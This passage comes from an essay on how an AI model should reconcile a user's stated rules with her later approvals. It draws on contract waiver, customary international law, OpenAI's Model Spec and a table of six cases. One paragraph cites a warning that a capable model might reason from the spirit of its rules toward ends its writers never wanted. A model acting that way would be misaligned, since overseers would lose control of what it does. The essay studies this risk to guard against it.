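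The first step in the owner's case would be to reconcile her rule with her approvals. She may have meant "Never go through my conversations", which would allow the assistant to look up a door code but not to search for gift ideas. If that interpretation seems strained, her words prevail unless her approvals amount to a waiver. The approvals are weak evidence of a waiver because, although she could have objected each time, a prompt such as "Allow access to messages?" may not have told her what the assistant was going to read.

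An assistant also has less reason to infer a waiver from its owner's conduct than a seller has to infer one from a buyer's. A seller who has planned deliveries around Tuesdays may lose money if the buyer suddenly insists on Monday. The assistant loses nothing if its owner insists on her rule, and it can usually ask her whether she still wants it. Ranking words above conduct therefore suits assistants better than the exception for waivers does.

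### Practice and belief in international law

International law includes unwritten customary rules, which lawyers have to infer from what states do and say. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explains how in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A customary rule requires both a general practice and acceptance of that practice as a legal right or obligation. Practice without that acceptance is only a habit, such as rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state, which governments don't think the law requires. A belief about the law that practice doesn't support is "mere aspiration". Lawyers must look for evidence of the practice and the belief separately, and may not infer the belief just because the practice exists.

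The United Nations commentary also gives advice on interpreting conduct, much of which would be useful to an assistant:

- Conduct that conflicts with a recognized rule should generally count as a breach of it, and not as a sign of a new rule. If a state defends its conduct by claiming an exception, it confirms the rule.
- A failure to object counts as acceptance only if the state knew about the practice, was able to react, and had reason to.
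- Casual or heated statements usually carry less weight than carefully considered ones.
- Conduct that is costly to a state, or against its interests, is better evidence that the state believes in a rule.
- Inaction counts as practice only if it is deliberate. This makes prohibitions hard to identify, because states that obey them may simply be doing nothing.

By these standards, the owner's approvals look more like breaches of her rule than signs that she has replaced it. At least two of them were convenient for her. A refusal that left her standing outside her friend's door for an hour would have been much stronger evidence of what she believes. If she explained an approval by saying she was locked out, she would be treating access to her messages as something that needs an excuse.

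The requirement of both practice and belief suits the customs of a group better than the limits of one person. The owner's rule is still a rule, not just an aspiration, even when she fails to follow it. However, the requirement could help developers choose default settings. If they find that most owners let assistants read their messages, that is evidence of a practice, but they should also find out whether owners think it is acceptable. An individual owner could still opt out. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a new customary rule does not bind a state that clearly objected while the rule was forming and has persistently maintained its objection. The owner objected clearly enough on the first day, but her three approvals mean that she did not maintain her objection persistently.

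### Explicit and inferred wishes in the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec also sets precedence rules. A hint is enough to override its weakest defaults. For example, in the October 2025 version, someone who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that swearing is fine (OpenAI, 2025). But a user's own instruction normally applies until a later message from the user contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean toward assuming that what came earlier still matters.

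Suppose a woman told her assistant last year never to share her location, and tonight she asks it to show her sister where she is while she walks home. Her new request prevails until she gets home. The assistant should then stop sharing, because nothing she said suggests she wanted to drop the rule.

OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, but within limits. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, a model can suggest what to say, but it must never contact the colleague on its own initiative. An agent needs a scope that both it and the user understand, covering what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. It must stay within this scope even when exceeding it seems best for the user. Under these rules, a model can use its guesses about a user's wishes to decide how to do a task, but not to expand the task.

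Every scope also has a time limit, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope. The agent's own earlier messages have no authority over what it does next. For example, if it once wrote "The owner allows access to messages", it could not later treat that sentence as the owner's permission.

It is less clear what counts as agreeing to a scope. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares an agent to a consultant working for a client and requires "explicit or implicit agreement". One of its examples is a user who has switched on an option that applies code changes automatically, which is almost the same as stating a rule. Clicking Allow three times seems a much weaker basis for implicit agreement to a fourth reading.

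Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thinks such a system can work well only if models follow the spirit of their rules, but he also warns that, under enough logical pressure, a very capable model could reason its way from the spirit of a rule to something its writers never wanted. He compares this to Isaac Asimov's novels, where robots that may not harm a human being eventually conclude that they must look after humanity as a whole. A strict scope offers some protection, as long as the model doesn't reinterpret the scope as well.

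### When to override a rule or an approval

The most important condition is whether the person's conduct tightens or loosens a limit. Suppose again that crossing a boundary is fifty times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. If a man's rule allows something but his conduct suggests that he minds, even a 2% chance that he does is enough reason to stop and ask. If his rule forbids something but his conduct suggests that he doesn't mind, the assistant would have to be at least 98% sure of that to go ahead without asking, and would still have only a prediction. The assistant should therefore apply a tighter limit immediately, but propose a new rule before loosening one. The exception is when stopping could itself do harm. If a man refuses one payment to his landlord, the assistant should quickly ask him why, because silently canceling the rent could get him evicted.

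How seriously to take an approval depends on how much attention the owner gave it. If she sometimes refuses similar requests, edits them before approving, or at least takes long enough to read them, she is probably making real decisions. Several such approvals, given with her rule on the screen, would be a good reason to suggest changing the rule, but quick approvals at the end of a long series of prompts would not.

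Knowing the reason for a rule helps the assistant tell when the rule may be out of date. Suppose the owner made a rule because she didn't want the company that runs her assistant to keep copies of her messages, and the company then stops keeping copies. The assistant could tell her this and ask whether she still wants the rule. It shouldn't drop the rule without asking, since she may have had another reason she never mentioned. If she was also protecting what her friends told her in confidence, the company's new policy may make little difference.

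People set some rules because they expect to be tempted to break them. When a person later acts against such a rule, she is doing what she worried she would do, so even a hundred violations would not show that she had changed her mind. The assistant can check for this when she sets a rule by asking, "Should I stick to this even if you tell me not to?"

Recent evidence should usually get more weight, because people and circumstances change. But an approval is nearly always newer than the rule it conflicts with, so if the newest evidence always took priority, almost any conflicting approval would cancel a standing rule. A later instruction should replace a rule only if the person clearly had the rule in mind. Otherwise, the instruction should apply only to the action it concerns.

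The assistant can rely more on its own interpretation when an action can be undone than when it can't, as with reading a private message. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it suggests archiving them instead so that the user can recover any it misjudged.

Neither a person's rule nor her conduct can waive a limit that protects someone else, as with the rolling stops. Private messages are a mixed case because the owner may read what her friends sent her, and presumably may have help with it, but a friend who wrote to her about an illness might object if a company stored the message. When other people could be harmed, the assistant should usually follow the strictest of her rule, her conduct and the law.

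### Six cases

The table applies these conditions to six cases. Reasonable people could disagree about some of them, especially the betting site.

| Case | What should prevail | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner said "Never read my private messages", then approved three readings. She now wants a present for her sister. | Her rule. The approvals did not cover a search for gift ideas, and one may have been careless. | Ask her what her sister likes, or choose without the messages. Discuss the rule at another time. |
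| A man lets his assistant delete old promotional emails, but has twice restored receipts it deleted. | His conduct, because it tightens the limit. | Stop deleting receipts immediately, archive doubtful emails and tell him. |
| A woman blocks a betting site and tells her assistant to ignore any request to unblock it at night. She makes one at 1 a.m. | Her rule, because she foresaw this request. | Keep the block and offer to reconsider it during the day. |
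| A man's rule is "Ask before every payment". For 20 weeks, he has checked and edited his grocery order before approving it. | His rule for now, though his careful approvals are a good reason to loosen it. | Suggest a narrow exception for this shop, up to a fixed amount. Keep asking until he accepts it. |
| The owner is unconscious in a hospital, and a doctor urgently needs to know her allergies. | The probable purpose of her rule, because she cannot answer and waiting could be dangerous. | Look up only the allergies, give them to the doctor and tell her afterwards. |
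| A driver always rolls through stop signs and sets her car to do the same. | The law, because stop signs protect other people. | Stop completely, without asking her. |

Asking makes sense when the assistant is unsure what a rule covers and the person can think clearly and answer in time. The birthday present case is more complicated because the owner's "never" also ruled out asking to read her messages. If the assistant could ask whenever a message looked useful, her rule would be no stricter than "Ask me first", and sooner or later she would probably approve a request without thinking.

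The assistant should therefore ask the user about the rule when no task depends on the answer. It could say, "You told me never to read your private messages, but you have let me do it three times. Should I stop asking, look up single facts when you need them, or ask you each time?" One such question could replace many later prompts. If she keeps the rule, the assistant should not raise the subject again unless something relevant changes.
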